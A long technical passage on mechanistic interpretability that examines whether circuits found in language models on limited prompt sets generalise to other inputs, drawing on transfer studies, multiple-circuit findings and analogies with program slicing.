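A component can be silent without outputting 0. Suppose one always adds 3 to the output on the studied inputs and adds other amounts on other inputs. Zero ablation would reveal it, because the output would drop by 3. Average ablation would not, because it would put the 3 back, and so would substituting the component's activation from another studied input. Backup components can also be silent while the part they back up is working.

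Real language models may contain something similar. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* found that many of the sentences on which the Mary and John circuit did worst involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. It suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active when such an object appears. This is a hypothesis, since the study did not identify those parts. The dataset had only eight possible objects, so others may cause worse failures.

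Researchers can detect a silent component without finding an input that activates it. In the two-unit network, they can tell the three versions apart by reading the weights or by forcing the second unit to output 2, which raises the first version's output by 20. Neither method shows that any real input makes the unit output 2. If the two units were part of a larger network whose earlier layers never let x2 rise above 1, the weight would make no difference. Static slices are imprecise for the same reason.

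The choice of reference inputs can help too. Suppose x1 is always 1 in the training data, and x2 is 7 in a tenth of it and between 0 and 1 in the rest. The second unit's average output is then 0.2. When an input doesn't activate the unit, NNSlicer would treat the output of 0 as a departure from this average and still include the unit in the slice. But if no training input activated the unit, the average would be 0 and NNSlicer would miss the unit too.

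Even a complete circuit can be hard to describe correctly. Because x1 was 1 throughout, the first unit could be described as outputting 1, copying x1 or squaring x1. Running the unit with x1 = 3 would favour copying, but running it with x1 = −3 would show that this description is also wrong. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) makes the general point that ablation results are often compatible with several analyses.

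### What carries over to other inputs

Some conclusions from a limited set of inputs are still safe. If ablating a head changes the answer on one prompt, then that head can affect the network's output, whatever happens on other prompts.

The claim that nothing else matters is different because it covers every component outside the circuit and every input. In the two-unit network, the single input x2 = 7 refutes it, while no number of inputs with x2 below 5 could establish it. As researchers study more inputs, they may have to move some components from their list of components that seem safe to ignore to their list of those that can matter, but they never have to move one back.

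The remaining claim is fairly weak. We can't infer from it how often the component matters or what it will do on another input. The first unit in the example, for instance, has no effect while x1 is negative. The claim also depends on the replacement value. A head may never output zero, in which case zero ablation shows how the network responds to an artificial situation. Substituting an activation from a real prompt gives better evidence, although that activation may never occur together with the rest of the prompt being studied.

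*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction, using refusal as an example. If changing some of a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests more or less often, researchers can conclude that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't conclude that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model might do the same job, or that the effect will persist on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

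Research papers often leave this unclear. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence justified. They blame the field's unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. For example, "This circuit performs the task" can mean that the circuit is sufficient on the tested prompts, that it is the only such circuit, or that it is sufficient on all inputs.

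### When the mix of inputs changes

A test on some inputs limits errors elsewhere in one case, when the new inputs are the same as the old ones but occur in different proportions. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of input x in the original and new task distributions. Let d(x) ≥ 0 be the disagreement between circuit and model on x. For example, d(x) could be 1 when they give different answers and 0 when they agree.

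If M is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x), then

average disagreement under Q = Σ Q(x) d(x) = Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x)) × d(x) ≤ M × Σ P(x) d(x)

and the last sum is the average disagreement under P. If the circuit and the model disagree on 1% of inputs under P, and no input is more than 20 times as common under Q, they disagree on at most 20% under Q (0.01 × 20 = 0.2). The worst case can really happen. If the circuit's failures are exactly the inputs that become 20 times as common, the new rate is 20%.

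The bound no longer applies if Q includes inputs that have zero probability under P, because the ratio is then infinite. In the two-unit network, the average disagreement on the studied inputs is 0, but the circuit is wrong by 20 at x2 = 7. The Mary and John distribution consists of 15 templates, so nearly every ordinary English sentence has zero probability under it, and the circuit's score on the templates does not limit its errors on those sentences.

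Even a finite ratio can grow very quickly with the length of a text. If each word of a 15-word sentence is 22% more likely under Q than under P, given the words before it, the whole sentence is about 20 times as likely. If each word is twice as likely, the ratio is 32,768. Multiplying 1% by 32,768 gives a limit far above 100%, which is uninformative.

The bound also doesn't work for the usual faithfulness score, because positive and negative errors can cancel out. The invented circuit from earlier had a lead for the right name of 7.5 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half, while the model's lead was always 4.0. The circuit's errors cancelled, so its faithfulness was a perfect 1. If Q contains only the second half of the prompts, no prompt is more than twice as common as before, yet the faithfulness falls to 0. The bound does hold for the average size of the error, which is 3.5 under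 both P and Q, well within the limit of 7 under Q.

Researchers who want to allow for such changes should therefore report disagreement for each prompt, including the worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* calculates how many random samples this takes. With 1,736 samples, there is a 99% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile divergence is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. That limits the divergence for 99% of the distribution, but the other 1% could be much worse. Under a ratio of 20, that 1% could make up a fifth of the new inputs.

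### Do trained networks reuse their mechanisms?

An obvious objection to the two-unit network is that someone designed it to prove a point, whereas real networks are trained. Training adjusts a network's parameters to do well on an enormous variety of text, and a network with a limited number of parameters can't have a separate mechanism for every sentence, so it has to reuse mechanisms. If so, a circuit found on a few hundred prompts is probably one the network also uses on other inputs, and the mere possibility of a silent component is a poor reason to assume that one will interfere.

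*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides good evidence for this. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues studied a simple copying task in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some other tokens, and then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They found 75 circuits in all, with separate ones for very common tokens, very rare tokens and groups in between.

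The circuits contained different connections, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group also helped the models copy tokens from the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search had picked different, interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Someone who had studied only common tokens would have learned a good deal about how these models copy rare ones.

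That experiment, however, changed only the tokens and not the task. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the same researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. In six of the trained networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The networks learned these separate mechanisms in training because the task called for them. Someone who looked only at prompts with the copying cue could easily have missed the components used for the other rule.

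To conclude that a circuit faithful on the old inputs is also faithful on the new ones, the objection therefore also has to assume that the circuit's components will do the same job there, and that no component that was silent before will change the output. The second assumption is about components the circuit leaves out. A high faithfulness score on the old inputs cannot support it, because the score would be the same without the silent components.

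In causal inference, transportability is the general problem of when an effect found in one setting also holds in another. Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to state explicitly the conditions under which an effect carries over. They leave open whether the theory can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will affect as intended.

The premise is reasonable when only the names in a sentence change, and much less so when the task changes. A backdoor is designed to make it false. People who worry about backdoors can't assume that trained networks are not built adversarially, because that is what they need to find out.

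Sometimes a proof can replace the premise. In the two-unit network, the second unit outputs 0 whenever x2 is 5 or less. The first unit is therefore an exact explanation for all such inputs, even x1 = 1,000 and x2 = 4, which is far from the inputs studied. This explanation is the counterpart of a conditioned slice, and proving it takes one line of arithmetic about the unit that the circuit omits.

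The online essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* argues that researchers should aim for explanations like this, which are exact within a limited domain. It says that no foreseeable technique could provide guarantees over every input to a leading language model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) mentions work that uses formal verification to certify a circuit under small changes to the input. Without such a proof, the premise needs support from experiments that run a circuit on kinds of input that weren't used to find it.

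## How well do circuits found on some inputs fit other inputs?

The most direct way to test whether a circuit fits other inputs is to find it on one kind of prompt and run it on another. Rai and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small and two much larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four tasks: choosing between Mary and John, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model is given a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to predict what one of the boxes contains.

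### New versions of the same task

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of these tasks. A variant keeps the rule that determines the right answer but changes something else, such as the number of people in the sentence, active or passive wording, or whether people are identified by names or single letters. For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of the model's connections, and tested it on 200 more. They then ran each circuit on another variant's test prompts and compared its faithfulness with that of the other variant's own circuit. They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it was larger than the choice of test prompts could explain.

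This gave 136 pairs of variants, counting each model separately. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did.

| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

If we count the two directions separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) worked. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so this isn't a general success rate for circuits. The circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, while those for Mary and John transferred both ways in only 3 of 21 pairs.

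When one variant of a task needs everything another needs and something more, the comparison with program slices would lead us to expect circuits to transfer only from the more demanding variant to the less demanding one. A slice that is correct under a broad condition is also correct under a narrower one, but not the other way round. In Llama, for example, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two did not work on sums of three.

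In Qwen, the entity-binding circuit for the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about that item, but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth. Transfer weakened gradually with the distance between positions, so a test on the second item alone would probably have suggested that the circuit transferred well.

The circuits' connections changed gradually too. The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Overlap was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth. But across all the pairs, overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.45 where neither circuit transferred, 0.55 where one did and 0.54 where both did.

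A failed transfer shows that the circuit leaves out something necessary for the model's behaviour on the new prompts, but not that the model uses a different mechanism there. For example, a connection that matters slightly for the first item and a great deal for the eighth could miss the 5% cutoff on one set of prompts and meet it on the other.

### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit can also fit two kinds of prompt when the model handles them by different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this with addition and entity binding in Llama. The circuit for each task failed on the other. The researchers then put equal numbers of prompts from both tasks into one dataset and searched for a single circuit, again keeping 5% of the connections.

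| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had combined parts of two mechanisms into one circuit, and the faithfulness score did not reveal this.

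Researchers can do the same thing by accident when they build a dataset for what they consider one task. If they then describe the circuit as a single procedure, the description may fit none of the prompts exactly, and it will be a poor basis for predicting what happens when the proportions change.

Mixing prompts hides uncommon mechanisms in a different way, because the search averages each connection's importance over all the prompts. If a connection matters on only one prompt in a hundred, its average importance is about a hundredth of its importance on that prompt, so it will probably fall below the cutoff. Rai and colleagues warn that such a search may only partly recover mechanisms that the model uses on few of the prompts.

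### Failures within a single task

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* had already reported failures on a finer scale in 2024. One of the worst cases for the Mary and John circuit was the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2 small strongly preferred "Tiffany", but the circuit's top answer was "them" when the replacement activations came from a sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. Four of the circuit's ten worst cases involved a basketball, so romantic objects don't explain all of its failures.

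The study repeated the test with replacement sentences that kept the same place and object, because changing them may be a harsher test than the circuits' discoverers intended. The average divergence fell, but the worst case for the name circuit was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

The circuit that completes a date with a later year also fit well on average, but without such serious failures. Its largest divergence, 5.31, was about the same as the name circuit's average of 5.15, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. Those cases diverged most because they paired a late year such as 1694, which few two-digit endings can follow, with a replacement such as 1601, which nearly all can.

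The 2024 study proposed using the worst cases to improve the search for circuits. Later work has looked more at which kinds of prompt can be grouped together. Such groups are useful for prediction because anyone can check, before running a circuit, whether a question is about the eighth item in a list. A list of the worst prompts in a large sample is little help in predicting how well a circuit will fit the next prompt.

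*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) took this furthest by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Franco, Tassis and colleagues wrote 3,000 sentences of the Mary and John kind, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and studied every sentence that a model completed correctly. Their method starts from the components that directly affect the correct name's score. For each attention head involved, it looks for a small set of incoming signals without which the head would attend much less to the relevant token, then traces those signals back in the same way.

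The circuits fell into families, but the families differed between models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits divided mainly by whether the giver's name came first or second at the start of the sentence. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they divided mainly by wording, and the order of the names made little consistent difference. In Gemma-2 2B, they showed only a weak tendency to divide by either. Whether a change to a prompt is minor therefore depends on the model. In GPT-2 small, the change that most affects the circuits is swapping the two names, which looks trivial to a person.

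Franco and colleagues saw families of similar-looking circuits most clearly when they compared the signals passing along each connection as well as the connections themselves. The same connection can carry different information on different prompts, which a list of components and connections would not show. But Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts.

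Before searching for circuits, Rai and colleagues estimated how much each connection mattered on each prompt and grouped prompts with similar patterns. They then found one circuit per group. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the two variants fell mainly into different groups, although the method did not use variant labels. The resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in four of these seven pairs, whereas random grouping produced any such division in only two.

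For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also leave open how to decide which group a new prompt belongs to, so a researcher with five good circuits wouldn't know which one to use for it.

### Different circuits, same mechanism

Circuits found on two sets of inputs can differ because the model does different things on them, or because the search is unstable. The copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues is the most careful attempt to distinguish these explanations. They ran the search three times for each of their groups of common and rare tokens, sampling new tokens each time.

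In the largest model, circuits from repeated searches within the same group had an average overlap of only 0.385, close to the 0.366 for circuits from different groups. Nearly all of the apparent difference between groups was therefore noise. Without the repeated searches as a baseline, the low overlap between groups would have looked like strong evidence that the model copies common and rare tokens differently.

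To test what the differing connections do, they started from the connections that all the groups' circuits shared, added those specific to one group, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that group's tokens and by 0.733 on the others, so about 97% of the gain carried over. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.010. This suggests that the added connections don't belong to a mechanism for one group, since such connections should have helped mainly that group.

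They also swapped activations between prompts from different groups. In all but the smallest model, the output then followed the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same group.

These tests would mean little if they always came out this way. The small networks that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to follow two separate rules show that they don't:

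| | Copying common and rare tokens, largest model | Networks with two separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, repeated searches on one kind of input | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Overlap, searches on different kinds of input | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Share of the accuracy gain that carried over | 97% | −6% |

The evidence that copying uses one mechanism is good, and the main result held for a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun earlier in the sentence. But in the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found on more common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common ones. In the second task, the circuits for rarer tokens were not consistently larger, and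 the accuracy gap was reversed in four of the five models.

A circuit found on one kind of input can therefore fit another kind badly even when the model uses the same mechanism on both. This could explain many of the one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found, because they estimated noise by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't capture differences between repeated searches. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are harder to explain this way, because each circuit lacked something necessary for the other's prompts. The fall from 0.93 to 0.27 is also far larger than any difference Bayat Makou and colleagues saw between repeated searches. In their tests, a circuit's accuracy on a new sample of the same kind was on average within 2% of its accuracy on the sample it was found on.

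The result also depends on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a chosen component, even those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the largest model's shared core this way, its accuracy was 0.85 higher than with only the selected connections. A transfer test that keeps the rejected connections can make a very incomplete circuit appear to fit.

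In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat the noise as a sampling problem, since a circuit depends on which prompts happened to be in the dataset. They created 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts from the original at random, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each version. They also varied the wording, the replacement activations and the search settings. The circuits were unstable under nearly all of these changes, in tests that covered three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

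Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues computed each connection's effect exactly, and it still varied widely between prompts drawn from the same distribution. The usual approximations add further error. A circuit includes only connections whose measured effect is above a cutoff, so a small change in that measurement can add or remove a connection. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked connections by a different measure of importance, those specific to one group of tokens tended to fall near or below such a cutoff, while shared connections ranked well above it.

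Repeating the search as a safeguard takes little computing time compared with most interpretability research, though the 75 circuits in the copying study still took about 736 GPU hours.

### Several circuits that fit perfectly

More data would reduce the sampling noise but might still leave more than one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. In it, they found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit's neurons could be described as logical steps in more than 500 ways that fit their activations.

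As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (a circuit together with a description of its steps) rose from 38 to about 910,000. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits that worked in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations for each one, at least up to four functions, presumably because less of the network was spare. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they might have fewer explanations for each than their size suggests, but nobody can check every circuit in a language model.

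In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. After finding one circuit for the Mary and John task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections found in either. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. When they repeated the search 20 times, the circuits averaged over 99% accuracy but had only 11 connections in common.

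Even a small common core depended on how Chen and colleagues defined the task. Three connections, running from the input through the first block of neurons and one attention head to the output, got 86.7% of the names right on their own. Removing all three from circuits already found cut the average accuracy to about 52%, and a new search that excluded them found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when the researchers split the sentences by the order of the names, they found sparse circuits that worked well for each order without any of the three. Removing any one of the three from the full model did almost no harm, while removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%, so testing connections one at a time would have missed their importance.

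Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why such alternatives exist. Suppose each connection adds something to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and the model answers correctly as long as the total is well above zero. The number of possible sets of connections doubles with every connection in the network, so there are far more sets than totals that can be told apart. Many sets that have little in common must therefore give nearly the same total, and so the same answer.

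The totals match on the inputs of the task, but each connection may contribute something different on other inputs. Here is an invented example with four connections, a to d:

| | a | b | c | d | Full network | Circuit a + b | Circuit c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied inputs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| New input | 2 | 1 | −5 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −4 |

On the studied inputs, both circuits choose the right name, as the network does. On the new input, the network and the second circuit choose the wrong name, but the first circuit does not. If c had contributed −2 instead, the network's total would have been 2, and the first circuit would have matched its answer while the second, with a total of −1, would not. We therefore can't tell from the studied inputs which circuit will better predict the network's answers on new ones.

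When several circuits for the same model give different answers on a new input, at most one of those answers can match the model's, so disagreement is a good reason to run the full model. Agreement is weaker evidence that the circuits are right, because they may all leave out a component that had no effect on the inputs used to find them but matters on the new one.

Chen and colleagues may overstate how many mechanisms the working model has, because accuracy is a lenient test. It requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one. When they used another search method, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.064 if circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 if they had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution. The stricter test rules out many of the alternatives, but not all.

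A control test in the same paper also complicates the claim that each circuit independently supports the task in normal operation. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections and nearly everything else in the network. Yet the remaining network chooses the right name only 46% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the parts around it are switched off. In both cases, its perfect accuracy in isolation does not show that it could do the task alone in the working model.

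### When the score prefers the worse circuit

When several circuits are available, the obvious choice is the one with the highest faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that circuit also best reproduces the model's answers on new prompts. The new prompts came from the same tasks as the old ones, so this test is easier than transfer to another variant.

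One study ran four search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models and compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same method. It measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts as the divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the model's. On another 100 prompts, it measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer or, for the year task, a valid answer. The circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

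In these misranked pairs, the preferred circuit was usually only slightly worse, by about one or two percentage points on average. With 100 test prompts, chance could account for some of that difference. The two measures also differ slightly, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still give a different answer the highest probability by a narrow margin.

Zero ablation gave much worse rankings. For one method, it misranked 42.9% of pairs, with an average loss of nearly 12 points. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by replacing some connections in published ones with others. On the year task, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs of these circuits, which is worse than choosing at random. Part of this gap reflects a disagreement between ablation methods, because Geng and colleagues always measured performance on the new prompts by substituting activations from other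 prompts. But a researcher who selects circuits with one ablation method and uses them under other conditions faces the same disagreement.

In the same experiments, published circuits differed widely in how well they fit new prompts from their own tasks. The Mary and John circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99% of new prompts, while the circuit for code documentation did so on only 34%. Circuits of the same size as the code documentation circuit, found by automated searches, averaged between 28% and 37%.

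Geng and colleagues suspected that the misrankings arise because ablation changes the signals that reach the circuit from outside. They chose 100 pairs that had a real difference in performance and were ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. Then they replaced some of the ablated signals with the ones the intact model would have supplied. For 96 of the pairs, they found a group of signals that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts when restored. They tried up to 50 groups per pair, so the result shows that outside signals can decide the ranking, but not that restoring signals at random would usually correct it.

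Restoring very few signals was often enough to reverse the ranking. In 60 cases, it took about 5% of the groups of signals considered, typically 17 connections into a single component. So a circuit can depend heavily on a few inputs from parts of the network that it leaves out. A new kind of prompt may change those inputs, as ablation does, and we can't tell from the circuit alone what they need to be.

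## Can explanations of many single inputs be combined into one?

A circuit found on one kind of prompt often fits another kind badly. One possible remedy is to explain many inputs separately and combine the results into one circuit that contains every component from the separate ones. Such a circuit may be wrong as well as too large. Researchers who combined program slices this way found that the result can be wrong even on the inputs they had already explained, although it leaves out nothing that the separate slices included.

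### Two correct slices and a wrong program

De Lucia and colleagues show this with a seven-line program, in which we want to know the final value of x:

```
1  read n
2  x = 1
3  y = 2
4  if n is 1
5      y = 1
6  if y is 2
7      x = 2
```

For n = 1, line 5 changes y to 1, so the test on line 6 fails and x keeps the value 1 from line 2. The dynamic slice only has to be right for this one input, and line 2 doesn't depend on anything else, so the slice is the single line x = 1.

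For n = 2, the program skips line 5, the test on line 6 succeeds, and line 7 sets x to 2. The dynamic slice consists of lines 3, 6 and 7. It omits line 2 because line 7 overwrites its value, and lines 4 and 5 because they changed nothing in this run.

The union of the two slices, meaning every line that appears in at least one of them, is:

```
2  x = 1
3  y = 2
6  if y is 2
7      x = 2
```

This program never reads n and always ends with x = 2. That is correct for n = 2, but for n = 1 the original program gives 1.

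The union needs line 5, but neither slice contains it. Line 5 does nothing except stop line 7 from running when n is 1. The slice for n = 1 omits line 5 because it doesn't contain line 7, and the slice for n = 2 omits it because line 5 doesn't run on that input. Every other value of n gives the same slice as n = 2, so even the union over all possible inputs is wrong for n = 1.

De Lucia and colleagues found that static slices can fail to combine too. Suppose a program sets x to 2, adds 1, and then repeats both steps, so x ends as 3. Deleting the second "x = 2" and either addition leaves a valid static slice, in which x also ends as 3. The union of these two slices contains both additions but not the second "x = 2", so x ends as 4.

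A tool that traces dependences avoids this second failure, because it would keep the line that resets x. A tool that deletes lines and checks the result may remove that line, and most circuit searches are closer to this kind of tool.

### Keeping the lines that prevented a change

Relevant slicing repairs the seven-line example by also tracing potential dependences. Zhang, He and colleagues (2005), in *Experimental Evaluation of Using Dynamic Slices for Fault Location*, define these precisely. A statement that reads a variable potentially depends on a test if two conditions hold:

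- The test ran after the program last set the variable and before the statement read it.
- If the test had gone the other way, the program could have set the variable again in between.

For n = 1, the program sets x on line 2, and the test on line 6 then fails. If the test had succeeded, line 7 would have changed x, so the final value of x potentially depends on line 6. The relevant slice therefore includes line 6 and what determined the test's result, namely line 5, the test on line 4 and the value of n from line 1.

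| Line | Dynamic slice, n = 1 | Dynamic slice, n = 2 | Relevant slice, n = 1 | Relevant slice, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: read n | | | yes | yes |
| 2: x = 1 | yes | | yes | |
| 3: y = 2 | | yes | | yes |
| 4: if n is 1 | | | yes | yes |
| 5: y = 1 | | | yes | |
| 6: if y is 2 | | yes | yes | yes |
| 7: x = 2 | | yes | | yes |

The union of the two relevant slices is the whole program, which is correct for both inputs. Mulhern and Liblit report in *Effective Slicing* that any union of relevant slices gives the right values on every input used to build it. They attribute the earlier failures to the usual method of dynamic slicing, which traces only the dependences that had an effect in the run. They also propose a more precise kind of slice whose unions are smaller but still correct on those inputs.

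Programmers originally wanted relevant slices for debugging. Gyimóthy, Beszédes and Forgács point out in *An Efficient Relevant Slicing Method for Debugging* that a programmer looking for a bug also needs the statements that did not affect a variable but could have. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a mistake in a formula gives a variable the value 1 instead of 4. A later condition is then false when it should be true, so the program skips an assignment and outputs 4 instead of 0. The relevant slice for the output includes the faulty formula, but an ordinary dynamic slice omits it because the formula affected the output only by making the program skip the assignment.

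Such bugs may be uncommon. Zhang, Gupta and Gupta studied 19 real faults in widely used programs, and ordinary dynamic slices contained all of them. But a programmer tracing one failed run works only with code from that run, whereas a union combines code from different runs. A line that prevented something in one run may therefore be essential once the union includes what it prevented.

In 1995, Hall used simultaneous dynamic slicing, which looks for one slice that is correct on every input in a chosen set, instead of combining finished slices. For n = 1 and n = 2, that slice is again the whole program, since deleting any line would give a wrong result for one of the two inputs. Hall wanted to extract working parts of large systems, and reported that the method consistently produced smaller parts than three competing approaches. ORBS also produces slices of this kind, since it checks each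 deletion on all its test inputs.

De Lucia and colleagues expect the same difference for conditioned slices, which must be correct whenever a stated condition holds. A slice computed for "A or B" is probably valid for both conditions, but the union of a slice for A and a slice for B may not be.

### Inputs that nobody used

Relevant and simultaneous slices guarantee correct results only on the inputs used to compute them. Suppose we add two lines to the end of the program:

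```
8  if n is 3
9      x = 5
```

For n = 1 and n = 2, the new test fails. Both relevant slices include line 8, since x would have changed if the test had succeeded, but neither includes line 9, which never ran. For n = 3, the original program gives 5 and the union of the relevant slices gives 2. The programmer can at least see from line 8 that something may happen when n is 3. A simultaneous slice for n = 1 and n = 2 could delete both new lines, so the programmer would not see this.

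One way to cover every input would be to take the union of the dynamic slices for all of them, called the realizable slice. Mulhern and Liblit note that this is not computable in general. A program can have infinitely many inputs, and no algorithm can always determine whether some input makes a given line matter. A language model that accepts texts up to a fixed length has finitely many inputs, but too many to go through in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10⁷⁰ texts of just 15 tokens.

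In *Union Slices for Program Maintenance*, Beszédes, Faragó and colleagues therefore settle for the union of the slices from a set of test runs. The realizable slice contains everything in this union, and the static slice contains everything in the realizable slice. If the union equals the static slice, the realizable slice must equal both, but Beszédes and colleagues expect this only in programs of a few hundred lines at most. In their tests on three C programs, the unions were much smaller than the static slices and grew much more slowly after the first several representative runs.

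Szegedi, Gergely and colleagues, in *Verifying the Concept of Union Slices on Java Programs*, found the same pattern in five Java programs, using 20 to 100 test cases for each. The unions levelled off at 5–20% of the program, compared with 25–45% for static slices. The researchers suggest treating a union as finished once new tests stop running much new code, but say they can't tell how close the union is to the realizable slice.

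A union may stop growing only because the tests resemble one another. The largest of the five programs was an interpreter, which runs programs that its users write. It had 17,447 lines and 25 test cases, a tiny sample of the programs it might be given. Researchers combining circuits would find it even harder to tell that their tests are too narrow, because they have no list of unexecuted code to check.

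Beszédes and colleagues want their unions to show a programmer which parts of the code to read first. A union suits this purpose because every line in it mattered in at least one run, and it doesn't need to run as a program. Similarly, the union of many circuits can be a good list of components that sometimes matter, even if it doesn't work as a circuit.

### A network with an inhibitor

The seven-line program can be turned into a small network with two units, an inhibitor and a booster:

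inhibitor = 1 if n = 1, and 0 otherwise

y = 2 − inhibitor

booster = ReLU(y − 1)

out = 1 + booster

If n is a positive whole number, the inhibitor can be an ordinary ReLU unit that computes ReLU(2 − n). The constants 1 and 2 are fixed parts of the network, so only the two units can be ablated.

| | Inhibitor | y | Booster | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| n = 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

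For n = 1, setting both units to zero leaves the output at 1, so the smallest correct circuit contains neither unit. For n = 2, the smallest correct circuit is the booster alone, because the inhibitor already outputs 0 and setting it to zero changes nothing.

The union of these circuits is also the booster alone. If we run it on n = 1 with the inhibitor set to zero, y is 2, the booster outputs 1, and the output is 2 instead of 1. Each circuit matches the network exactly on its own input, but their union gives the wrong output on one of those inputs.

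Another replacement value doesn't solve the problem:

| Value in place of the inhibitor | Output for n = 1 (network: 1) | Output for n = 2 (network: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, its value when n = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, its value when n = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, its average over both | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In this network, n affects the output only through the inhibitor. If we replace the inhibitor with any constant, the circuit gives the same output for both inputs, so it can't be right on both.

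Whether a search finds the inhibitor depends on the order in which it tests connections. A search that starts at the output, like the one by Conmy and colleagues, first tests the booster's connection to the output. For n = 1 this connection carries a 0, so the search removes it. The inhibitor then has no route to the output, so the search removes it too.

If we instead ablate each unit separately in the intact network, removing the inhibitor on n = 1 raises the output from 1 to 2, which shows that the inhibitor matters. Adding every unit whose removal changes the output to the circuit would be a rough counterpart of relevant slicing. This works here, but it can miss inhibitors that back each other up. Suppose the network has two identical inhibitors, so that y = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 when n = 1. Removing either one raises y to 1, but the booster still outputs 0, so the network's output doesn't change.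 We see the inhibitors' effect only if we remove both. Real models contain this kind of redundancy, as the backup heads in the Mary and John circuit show.

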